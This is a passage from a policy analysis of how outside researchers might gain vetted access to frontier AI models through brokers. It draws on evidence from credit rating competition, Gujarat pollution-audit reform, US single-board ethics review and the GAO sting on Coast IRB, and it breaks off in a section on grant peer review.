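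A ban on working for two developers at once would affect bargaining as well as secrecy. If it applied to whole organisations, each developer would have its own evaluators, and no evaluator could compare terms or use access at one company as leverage at another. A central broker couldn't operate under such a rule. A ban that applied only to individual staff would be much easier to work under, though organisations would have to hire more people. METR later announced embedded work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the developers evidently didn't impose the organisation-wide ban on everyone.

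The terms seem to have improved quickly. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before already decided what to publish, though it reserves the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

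Anthropic's reply suggests that an evaluator's record affects the terms it can negotiate. A newcomer has to let the developer approve its reports, while an established evaluator gets more freedom. A central broker could build up trust with developers and use it on behalf of researchers with no record of their own, which would greatly help a small university team. Several brokers would each have to earn that trust separately.

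### Common terms without a merger

Evaluators had already begun to set out shared demands. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

- evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings
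- each developer embeds several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree
- evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only certain interests, such as intellectual property and security
- developers don't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and funding doesn't dry up because of them
- evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff, apart from sensitive customer and other third-party data

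The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as one way to turn such demands into fixed terms. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the standard's early adopters.

Several brokers can achieve part of what a central broker would by agreeing on minimum terms. In the invented example, the second broker weakened the first by offering the developer 60 points. If both brokers had promised never to offer more than 50, the developer would have gained nothing by switching. The brokers could still have kept separate staff, reviewers and facilities, though competition law might limit how closely rivals can coordinate on things like fees.

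The promise has to be kept, and boycotts of publishers suggest that this is difficult. More than 18,000 researchers have signed the Cost of Knowledge, a pledge started in 2012 not to publish in, review for or edit Elsevier's journals. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis in which 38% of those who had promised not to publish with Elsevier had later done so. The forum's signatories signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind their organisations. A consulting firm outside the group could also still accept weaker terms. Brokers that depended on a shared facility or funder would find it harder to accept such terms if that body made the minimum terms a condition of its support.

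The letter's second condition also shows that many evaluators want developers to embed several organisations at once, rather than have a single one speak for them all. That makes sense under Horn and Wolinsky's reasoning if the evaluators have different expertise and the developer needs all of them, but it would weaken their bargaining position if the developer could choose any one of them.

Common terms still can't force a developer to grant access. The letter separately calls for broader access for independent researchers, but its five conditions cover only embedded evaluators, so the university team would have to negotiate from scratch.

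## What happens when clients can choose their certifier

A developer that can choose between brokers might use the choice to get better contract terms, but also to get a less careful check. Broker shopping means choosing the broker that seems likely to be most lenient, and researchers can do it too. The university team might look for a broker that asks few questions about risky experiments, while the developer might prefer one that lets it redact whatever it likes. No market of competing access brokers exists to study, so the evidence has to come from other certifiers, such as credit rating agencies, pollution auditors and garages that test car exhausts.

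Shopping for a certifier can distort verdicts in two ways. A client can collect several honest verdicts and use only the best one, or certifiers may lower their standards to keep clients who could leave, which economists call catering. Publishing every verdict would largely solve the first problem, but it wouldn't help much if all the certifiers had become lenient.

### The best of three honest verdicts

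Suppose three brokers each score a project's safety. Each score is the true value plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. No broker is biased, but if the team shows people only its highest score, that score will on average be too high by

3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

The gap between any two of the three brokers' scores averages 2σ/√π. For any three numbers, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, so for the three scores it averages 3σ/√π. The highest score is on average half that distance above the truth. With two brokers, the highest score averages about 0.56σ above the truth, and with five, about 1.16σ.

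Suppose a project deserves 60 points out of 100, the pass mark is 70, and each broker's score has a standard deviation (σ) of 10. As with the unilateralist's curse, extra brokers make a wrong approval more likely, raising the chance from about 16% with one broker to about 40% with three. Shopping among brokers also misleads anyone who relies on the winning score, because they see a 72 and don't know that two other brokers gave the project 58 and 61.

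Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a model of this kind of shopping in 2009 to explain the inflated credit ratings before the financial crisis. They summarised it in an article for CEPR, a network of economists. They argue that the trouble arose because assets became more complex. Bond issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so this couldn't explain why the trouble appeared only in the 2000s. When an asset is simple, the agencies give it nearly identical ratings, and the issuer publishes them all because more information reassures buyers. When it is complex, the ratings differ, and past a certain point the issuer gains more by hiding the worse ones. An issuer might even make its next asset more complex to get a wider spread of ratings to choose from.

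Teams with routine proposals would have little reason to shop around for a certifier, because competent reviewers would largely agree about a short study of a model's answers. But they could easily disagree about whether a new way of altering activations would help someone remove a model's safeguards. Shopping would therefore be most common among the proposals that most need careful review. A team might also do better with a vague proposal than a clear one, because reviewers would be more likely to disagree about it.

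### Lowering standards to win business

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) model shopping and catering together in *The Credit Ratings Game*. Agencies can understate risk to attract business, issuers can buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, two agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly would, even if they follow the same rating policy as the monopoly, because issuers can choose between two ratings. With the policy held fixed, this harm comes from shopping alone. The model also shows that catering increases when more investors are trusting, or when agencies expect inflated ratings to do less damage to their reputations.

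A simplified example with invented numbers shows how reputation works. A broker earns a fee f from a client only if it gives a favourable verdict. If the project is actually unsafe, there is a probability p that the mistake becomes public, and the broker then loses future profits worth R. Leniency pays when

f > pR

If a lenient verdict earns the broker a $1 million fee but carries a 1% chance of losing future profits worth $200 million, it costs the broker $2 million on average, which is more than the fee. If a new rival reduces those future profits to $50 million, the average cost falls to $500,000, and the broker gains by being lenient.

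Competition could also have the opposite effect, because people who stop trusting a certifier can punish it only if they can switch to another. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

### Fitch's growing share of the ratings market

A credit rating grades how likely a company or a bond is to default, with AAA as the top grade. Two American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. A third, Fitch, then grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the older agencies' ratings of corporate borrowers from 1995 to 2006, using the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. They allowed for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the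 same year.

Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings were about a fifth of a step higher, equivalent to one firm in five moving up from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and adjusted for its accounts, the figure fell to about one firm in nine and the statistical evidence weakened.

The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, firms with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with safer "investment-grade" ratings. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

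Shopping can't easily explain this, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays. A company therefore can't suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the profits that the older agencies could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, dispute that Fitch caused the change. Something about an industry might both attract Fitch and raise the ratings of firms in it. When they controlled for such industry effects, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this problem, for example by predicting Fitch's later share of each industry from its 1995 share alone. Bae, Kang and Wang's finding is also about how high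 ratings were, so it doesn't by itself explain why ratings became worse at predicting default. Still, the effect is weak evidence for having a single broker, because it appears under one reasonable statistical method but not another.

The evidence is stronger for structured products, which are securities made by bundling loans and dividing them into slices. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, review the research on both markets and conclude that competition systematically biased ratings upward for structured products, while the results for corporate bonds conflict. (Bae also co-wrote the reply to Becker and Milbourn, so he was a party to that dispute.) In 2007, 60% of structured products worldwide had an AAA rating, compared with 1% of corporate issues. By June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the slices of one common type that it had rated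 AAA at issue between 2005 and 2007. Catering explains only part of this, because the agencies also made honest mistakes about how many mortgages could fail at once.

The review gives several reasons for the difference. Corporate bonds are fairly simple and have many issuers, whereas a few investment banks dominated the market for structured products and could threaten to take a lot of business elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn point out that issuers of structured products could also avoid an unwanted rating by withholding the information an agency needed. Access to frontier models looks more like the market for structured products, because a handful of developers control the information and the work is hard to judge from outside.

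### Who pays, and who reads the verdict

Early rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. That became harder once investors could photocopy them, and in the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a study of S&P, which made the change in 1974. Before the change, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's, which already charged issuers. Afterwards they rose to about the same level, with larger increases for weaker bonds and for large, frequent issuers.

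The same review describes what happened when Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating companies that S&P already covered. S&P's ratings of those companies fell and tracked market measures of risk more closely. Competition seems to have improved S&P's work here because the new rival had no reason to please the companies.

Competition has had mixed effects on the ratings of governments. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after the Canadian agency DBRS did, although DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators made the agencies less prone to inflate ratings for the sake of market share.

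A new rival can also be stricter than the existing certifier even though its clients pay it. In *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied ratings of American insurers, a market that the agency A.M. Best had dominated for decades. S&P entered in the late 1980s and grew from 25 full ratings of property and liability insurers in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the decade. Using public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, they found that an insurer had to be safer to get a given grade from S&P than to get a similar one from A.M. Best.

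Insurers paid for this stricter second opinion because A.M. Best put companies of quite different quality into the same broad grade. The better companies in each grade wanted to stand out, and a lenient rating wouldn't have helped. They also had demanding customers, since brokers often won't recommend an insurer to a business if A.M. Best rates it below A−. Doherty and colleagues found that A.M. Best responded to the competition by disclosing more information.

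Car owners have no such reason to want a strict exhaust test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York, where private garages test vehicles for the state. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The paper argues that competing firms will offer customers what they want even when it is illegal, especially if rules prevent the firms from competing on price. The link between competition and pass rates is a correlation, but the loss of customers whose cars failed supports this explanation.

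Research teams could want either a strict access broker or a lenient one. A laboratory that wanted a developer to trust it with white-box access might pay extra for approval from a broker known to be strict, much as the better insurers did. A team that needed only a signature before it could start would probably prefer a lenient broker, like a driver with an old car.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

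The most useful evidence comes from an experiment that changed how auditors got their work. In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

The rules contained several safeguards. Audit teams had to be qualified and renew their certificате every two years, could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The system still worked so badly that the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

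Factories were paying less for audits, on average, than a proper audit was estimated to cost. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. In a 2012 draft, Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and about 80% of the factories were textile plants. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business and turned to consulting, so competition was driving out the careful firms.

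Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the others:

- each factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit
- an independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings
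- in the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate

The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ordered repeat readings at a random sample of factories under the old system, to compare reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones. The four changes reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

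Factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely when it had evidence against them.

### Which change did the work?

Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show which part of the new system made the difference, because every factory in it got all the changes. The change in reports after the accuracy bonus began in the second year is evidence that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

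Random assignment ended shopping for auditors, since a factory could no longer dismiss its auditor for an unwelcome report. Random assignment alone would still have let auditors collect the fee without visiting the factory, but the repeat visits made that risky. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator removed them, but that mattered only if they were likely to be caught. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The parts of the reform probably depended on each other, so a reformer who copied only random assignment shouldn't expect the full 80%.

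Gujarat already certified auditors, limited how long a firm could audit the same factory, and threatened auditors with removal, but these safeguards weren't enough. Factories still chose and paid their auditors, and few people checked the readings.

Under all four changes, many private firms continued to do the audits, but their assignments, their pay and the repeat visits were centrally arranged. The experiment is therefore evidence for having one assigner. It doesn't compare several auditors with a monopoly, and a monopoly funded by the factories might have been just as lenient.

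The audits were easier to check than a broker's decisions would be. An engineer can return to a chimney or drain within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant again, but there is no such measurement of whether a research project was too dangerous to approve. A second panel can only say that it disagrees, and it may share the first panel's blind spots.

### Who would shop for an access broker?

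Researchers and developers would want different kinds of leniency. Most research teams would want fast, undemanding vetting. Developers have reason to want strict vetting, because a leak would hurt them, but they might also want a broker that admitted few critics, accepted extensive redactions and didn't complain when access was late. If several brokers catered mainly to researchers, they would wrongly approve more applicants. If they catered mainly to developers, wrong refusals and missing findings would be the greater problem.

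Brokers would probably cater more to developers than to research teams, because losing a team would mean losing one project, while losing a developer would leave a broker unable to offer anyone access to that company's models. Evaluators chosen by developers already raise this concern. Competing brokers may therefore be more likely to protect developers from embarrassment too readily than to let in too many dangerous projects. However, developers wouldn't guard equally well against every danger, since much of the harm from a published method for removing safeguards could fall on other people.

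How a broker is paid could strengthen or weaken these pressures. A fee for each approved project would reward approvals, and a yearly payment from each developer would reward keeping developers happy. Bolton and colleagues attribute the distortions in their model to the combination of catering and shopping with trusting investors. They propose that issuers pay before learning the rating and that agencies be required to disclose every rating they produce. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required payment up front. Brokers following both rules would charge for the review whatever the outcome and publish refusals as well as approvals. But a developer could still pay in advance this year and go to a more obliging broker next year. Skreta and Veldkamp warn that shopping and conflicts of interest can each bias ratings on their own, so fixing only one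 is unlikely to be enough.

Reputation works best when people quickly find out about mistakes and who made them. Becker and Milbourn contrast credit ratings, which may take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong, with stock analysts' short-term forecasts, where another study found that competition helped. A slow broker would soon become known for its delays, and a leak from its facility might also become public. But its wrong refusals would mostly stay hidden, as would any findings it helped a developer remove.

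A broker could also have one reputation among developers and another among the public. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a model in which a rating agency with only a few regular clients has a reason to become known among them for leniency, without the public finding out. A broker could be in the same position because there are so few frontier developers. The review also cites a finding that companies with an 11-year relationship with an agency got ratings about 0.6 steps higher than similar companies in their first year with one, even though their bonds seemed riskier. Having only one broker would prevent developers from shopping around, but that broker would have long relationships with all of them.

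Specialist brokers might avoid some of the pressure. Thanassoulis (2022) argues that markets with many small competitors aren't vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche.

### Assigning brokers by lot

Gujarat's arrangement suggests a way to have several brokers without letting researchers or developers choose among them. Researchers would apply to a small central office, which would draw a broker at random from those qualified to judge the project. The broker would receive a flat fee, whether it approved the project or refused it, from a pool that every developer paid into.

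The fee would have to cover a proper review. If the office gave the work to the lowest bidder, careful brokers might leave, as many of Gujarat's best auditors did. Applicants would also still need a way to appeal, because a lottery could assign them an unusually harsh broker.

A second broker could recheck a random fifth of the first broker's decisions. It should check refusals as well as approvals, because brokers that lose money only for wrong approvals will learn to refuse anything doubtful. Random checks are better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If the first broker made one bad decision in a year, the second would have an 80% chance of missing it. If the first made ten, the chance of missing them all would be about 11%.

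The central office would need little expertise, since it wouldn't judge proposals. Anyone could verify the draw if the office published how it was done. The office would still have some power, because it would decide which brokers are qualified and who does the rechecking. A developer that wanted a pliant broker might try to influence the list of qualified brokers instead.

Local circumstances helped in Gujarat. 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations and supported this one, explains that the regulator took up the findings partly because it had helped run the study and because industry and auditors already agreed that the old system wasn't working. The law also required the audits, and a factory that didn't submit one could lose its water and electricity.

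No comparable law requires developers to open their models to researchers, so a developer could reject the broker the lottery assigned. It might agree in advance to accept any broker from a list of those that met its security requirements, but if it could remove as many names as it liked, it could still choose its own broker. Letting each developer remove one broker from a list of five would give it some protection against a broker it distrusted and still leave the choice among the other four to chance.

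## Ethics review before and after the US single-board rule

The United States has tried both arrangements in medical research. At first, a separate institutional review board (IRB) reviewed a study for each hospital taking part, and later, for much of the research, a single board reviewed each study. An IRB is a committee that examines research on people before it begins. It checks that researchers have kept the risks to participants low and that people will understand those risks before agreeing to take part. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it.

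Congress made ethics review boards compulsory for much federally funded research in 1974. Two years earlier, a press report had revealed that US government researchers in Tuskegee had followed Black men with syphilis for decades without offering them penicillin. The law made each institution that applied for funds responsible for review, so universities and hospitals set up their own boards. A study at twenty hospitals usually needed approval from twenty boards, which all read the same protocol, the document setting out what the researchers will do.

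### Twenty committees, one protocol

If a study was planned for twenty hospitals, each with its own board, one board's refusal kept it out of that hospital but didn't stop it at the other nineteen. The boards therefore weren't a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, where one refusal stops a project. Requests for changes caused more trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each board has a 10% chance of wanting some change to the protocol. If twenty boards decide independently, the chance that at least one wants a change is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The researchers must then take the change back to the other nineteen boards or let one hospital run a slightly different study, which makes the results harder to combine. Similarly, if one board in ten is very slow, a study at twenty hospitals will probably be delayed by at least one of them.

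*The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, which describes a web platform for sharing reviews, cites earlier research in which boards contradicted each other over the same study and reviews used up large portions of grants. Some of that research suggested that duplicate review made studies less likely to meet ethical standards. According to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, Jerry Menikoff, who then ran the federal office that oversees the boards, offered a possible reason in 2010. He argued that responsibility becomes diffuse when many boards review one study, which could expose participants to undue risks. Each board can assume that another has carefully examined the difficult issues.

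The problem also occurs outside the US. In *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, McCausland, Haigh and colleagues (2024) describe the burden of applying to several local boards for an Irish study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities.

Boards sometimes agree, though. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* examined how the boards of 14 sites reviewed STAR-2, an American healthcare improvement study, and found that they mostly chose similar levels of review and took similar amounts of time. The researchers attributed this to the nature of the study and to the materials they had prepared for every site. The same boards might well have disagreed about a riskier study.

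### One board per study

The US Food and Drug Administration began encouraging shared ethics review in 2006, but many local boards were reluctant to defer to another board. Under a policy issued in 2016 and in force from 2018, the National Institutes of Health made the use of a single board a condition of funding for studies at several American sites. A similar requirement took effect in 2020 under the Common Rule, the regulation on human research that many federal agencies share, and now covers most federally funded research at more than one American institution.

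Each hospital signs an agreement to rely on the chosen board, and tells it about anything local that might matter, such as state law or the patients likely to enrol. Researchers' most common worry is that a single board will miss local issues like these. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* points out that the rules still don't specify what counts as local context, or whether some studies depend on it so heavily that a single board shouldn't review them.

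Trials that companies pay for themselves largely fall outside these requirements. The FDA's existing regulation, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*, lets institutions share a review but doesn't require them to. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed requiring American institutions in the same FDA-regulated study to use a single board. Nearly four years later, the FDA was still only "considering rulemaking", according to *Operation TrialBlazer*, the Department of Health and Human Services' plan to speed up clinical trials.

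BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) says the formal process can take more than a year. The rule is on the government's 2026 agenda, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Detailed Crosswalk* (2026), but the *Executive Order Review Search Results* for late October don't list it among the rules awaiting White House review. A drug company's trial at twenty hospitals can therefore still go through twenty reviews, although many companies already choose to use one board.

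### Did central review save time?

Using a single board reduces duplicate work, but it doesn't necessarily let a study start sooner. CENTER-TBI, a European study of traumatic brain injury, submitted the same protocol for ethics review in many countries. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median wait of 114 days. The quickest approvals took one day, in Serbia and Romania, and the slowest took 535 days, at a centre in the UK. Central review took longer, with a median of 138 days at 48 centres, compared with 50 days at the 10 centres that needed only a local decision.

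In some of the central systems, the first approval covered only the centres attached to the board that gave it, and the other centres also needed an extensive local review. The median wait in those systems was 189 days. The median was 98 days where one approval covered every centre in the country, which is still nearly twice the figure for local systems.

Countries with central boards may have slower health bureaucracies in general, so the comparison can't show that centralisation caused the delay. Centres that shared one national approval also weren't independent observations. Waiting time doesn't measure effort either, and a researcher with sixteen centres might prefer to wait 98 days for one decision rather than prepare sixteen applications.

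Judging by the STAR-2 figures, a faster decision may not help much. On average, the 14 sites took 45 days to submit the study to their boards, got approval 14 days later and started about 30 days after that. If a single board had approved the study instantly, the total would have fallen only from 89 days to 75. Replacing the 14 applications with one could have saved much more, because preparing them took three times as long as the reviews.

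Neither study measures the American rule, since one took place in Europe and the other used local boards. They do show that the rule could disappoint if hospitals repeat the central board's work or if the delay has other causes. HHS's plan mentions hospital contracts and patient enrolment as further causes of slow starts. A popular central board could also become overloaded. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, analysed 807 approved trials at five University of California campuses and identified high workload as one influence on approval times.

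The single-board rule's financial savings are also uncertain. A university often absorbs the cost of its own board, whereas an outside board charges the study. Part of the expense may therefore move from institutions to the research budget.

### Who chooses the board?

Under the old arrangement, a researcher who disliked a hospital's board could leave that hospital out of the study, but normally couldn't run the study there with another board's approval. Under the single-board rule, one board reviews each study, and the people who want the study approved help choose that board. For federally funded research, the lead institution can propose a board, but the funding agency must approve it. A company paying for its own trial can propose any board, but the hospitals must agree to rely on it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) lists how to select the board among the questions that institutions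 would need to settle if the FDA made single review compulsory.

The single-board rule favours boards whose business is reviewing other people's studies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, calls these boards independent because they don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. Many are commercial and depend on fees from the sponsors whose studies they review. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), independent boards reviewed 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Researchers GAO cites expected the single-board rules to increase independent boards' share, because these boards have more experience of reviewing for many sites at once.

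But the rules can't explain the whole rise. It began six years before the NIH policy took effect, and companies paid for many of the drug trials that GAO counted, which the rules don't cover. Sponsors were already choosing central review without being required to. The rise is therefore better evidence that centralising review creates business for commercial boards than that the federal requirement did.

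The number of independent boards fell even as their share of the work grew, partly because private equity firms invested in them and merged them. Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research* reports GAO's finding that two companies, WCG and Advarra, carried out about 92% of independent boards' drug reviews in 2021. That is roughly 44% of all the drug reviews GAO counted. About 2,300 boards are registered in the country, but sponsors have only two large commercial suppliers to choose from. The mergers give sponsors less room to shop around, but they also make it more likely that one company's poor practices affect many trials.

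In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023), three senators who had asked for the investigation argued that the private equity takeover had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, enough to reach each of the 2,300 boards about once every 17 years if spread evenly. The HHS office that shares the job aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting every board once would take more than 500 years. Both agencies consider factors such as how many studies a board reviews, so busy boards should be inspected more often. But neither agency had worked out how many inspections would be enough, and at these rates a lenient board had little chance of being caught.

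### A surgical gel that didn't exist

More than a decade before its 2023 report, GAO had tested the boards. Its investigators invented a company, Device Med-Systems, and a surgical product called Adhesiabloc. They wrote a protocol for testing the product on people and sent it to three independent boards under a made-up doctor's name. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the investigators based Adhesiabloc on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

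Two boards refused the protocol, and a third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it. According to figures presented at a congressional hearing in March 2009, Coast had rejected only one of 356 proposals in five years, while its revenue had more than doubled since 2004, to $9.3 million. Boards often ask for changes and then approve the revised study, so a low rejection rate alone doesn't show that a board is lax, but Coast had approved a proposal that two competitors refused. Coast agreed to stop taking on new FDA-regulated studies. In April it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its existing studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

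Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told BioWorld that the protocol had looked like an unremarkable, low-risk trial and that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials. He found it hard to understand why anyone would submit a fraudulent trial. The company also said that no patient in a trial it had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm, and that GAO had committed mail and wire fraud to carry out the test. Bart Stupak, a congressman at the hearing, replied in effect that a basic check would have exposed the deception, and accused Coast of caring more about its finances than about patients (BioWorld).

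The investigators also invented a review board and registered it with HHS. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how they used fictitious companies and counterfeit documents to test several parts of the system. HHS officials said they didn't check whether the information in registrations was true, lacked the staff to do it, and didn't think it worthwhile. The department later added notices to its website saying that registration did not indicate a board's competence.

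One approval out of three shows that a determined sponsor, who needed only one approval, could find a lenient board. Three boards are too few to show how common lenient boards were. With a random sample of that size, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of boards that would approve the protocol runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO also sent Adhesiabloc only to independent boards, so the test can't show whether university boards would have done better.

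Defenders of commercial boards can add that university boards have their own conflicts of interest, because they judge their colleagues' work and their employers benefit from the grants. Nobody has settled which kind of board protects participants better. GAO found in 2023 that the FDA and HHS had never assessed how well any kind of board does this. There is no validated measure, and boards are only one of several safeguards, so their effect is hard to isolate. HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to look for a way to measure boards' effectiveness.

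The lack of a measure of protection also weakens the case for the single-board rule. HHS's 2026 plan states that duplicate reviews bring participants no corresponding benefit. That may be true, but without such a measure, the department can't know whether additional boards sometimes caught problems that the others had missed.

### Many committees and one route in Britain

The UK has kept many ethics committees without making them compete for business. For research in the National Health Service, the Health Research Authority runs the committees in England and works with its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Researchers apply through one national system, and a favourable opinion from one committee covers every NHS site in the study. Each hospital still decides whether it has the staff and facilities to take part, but it doesn't repeat the ethics review.

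The committees charge applicants nothing and consist largely of volunteers, so they lose no income when they refuse a study. They also work under common procedures. A team that receives an unfavourable opinion can appeal, and a different committee then considers the application. The Health Research Authority has compared committees by giving several of them the same application, which is an easy way to find out how much a decision depends on which committee makes it.

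This is close to a federated arrangement, and it shows that applications can go through a single entry point without one body deciding them all. The process can still be slow, as the 535-day wait in the brain injury study shows, although one centre's experience is poor evidence about the whole country.

### Five developers instead of twenty hospitals

The university team could face the twenty-hospital problem if it wanted to look for its pattern in unreleased models from five developers. Each developer would vet the same people and read the same proposal, and any of them might ask for a change that made the results harder to compare. An access broker could review the project once, and each developer would add only what it alone knows, such as which details of its model are secret.

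Reliance agreements offer a template for this. SMART IRB, which the NIH plans to use more widely, gives hospitals standard terms for accepting another board's review. But the developers would have to accept the broker's decision. If all five repeated the full review, the team would face six reviews instead of five. The European centres had a similar problem when they waited for a central approval and then an extensive local one.

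An access broker couldn't use Coast's excuse. An ethics board can usually assume that its applicants are who they claim to be, because few people gain anything by running a fake trial. But someone who wanted to steal a model would gain a lot by posing as a researcher, so checking credentials is one of the broker's main jobs. Anyone who draws up a list of approved brokers could also repeat HHS's mistake of registering an invented board, and developers may treat a name on the list as proof that somebody has checked it.

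An access broker would also weigh different harms than an IRB does. Under the Common Rule, an IRB's risk assessment should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An IRB can therefore approve an experiment that is safe for its volunteers without asking whether the published method could help somebody hurt other people. That question would often be the most important one for an access broker.

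Biologists deal with some of these dangers through separate bodies. Many American institutions have biosafety committees alongside their ethics boards. Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes includes a July 2026 federal policy that restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. In August, the NIH proposed extending its biosafety oversight to more kinds of research, with stricter review for riskier work. An access broker could divide its vetting in the same way, with one panel judging whether a research team can keep a model secure and another judging what the team's findings might enable.

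An ethics board that wrongly approves a drug trial can suspend it when patients fall ill, and the patients can withdraw. People harmed by a leaked model never agreed to the study, and suspending it wouldn't recover the weights. A second security review could therefore be worth the delay before a team gets white-box access to an unreleased model, even if a second ethics review adds little protection for volunteers.

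## Do expert reviewers mark down novel research?

An ethics board mainly decides whether a study is acceptable, but an access broker with more sound proposals than places must also decide which are most worth doing. Scientists have long complained that expert panels prefer safe, familiar projects. If they are right, the university team might get access more easily for a tenth study of a known pattern than for the first study of a new one.

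The complaint often runs together three claims: that reviewers disagree with each other, that they can't predict which research will succeed, and that they penalise novelty. These problems need different remedies. A simple way to see this is to write each reviewer's score as

score = quality − penalty for novelty + random error

Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers divides the typical random error by √k, so adding reviewers reduces the effect of their disagreements. But if they all mark down unusual ideas, averaging leaves that shared penalty unchanged.

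### How much do reviewers disagree?

Most of the evidence comes from research grants, especially those of the NIH. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process and examined how 43 reviewers rated a shared set of 25 applications. The reviewers showed no agreement about which applications were better. They didn't even agree on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved.

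The same research team had also set up four mock panels and let them discuss the applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measure agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

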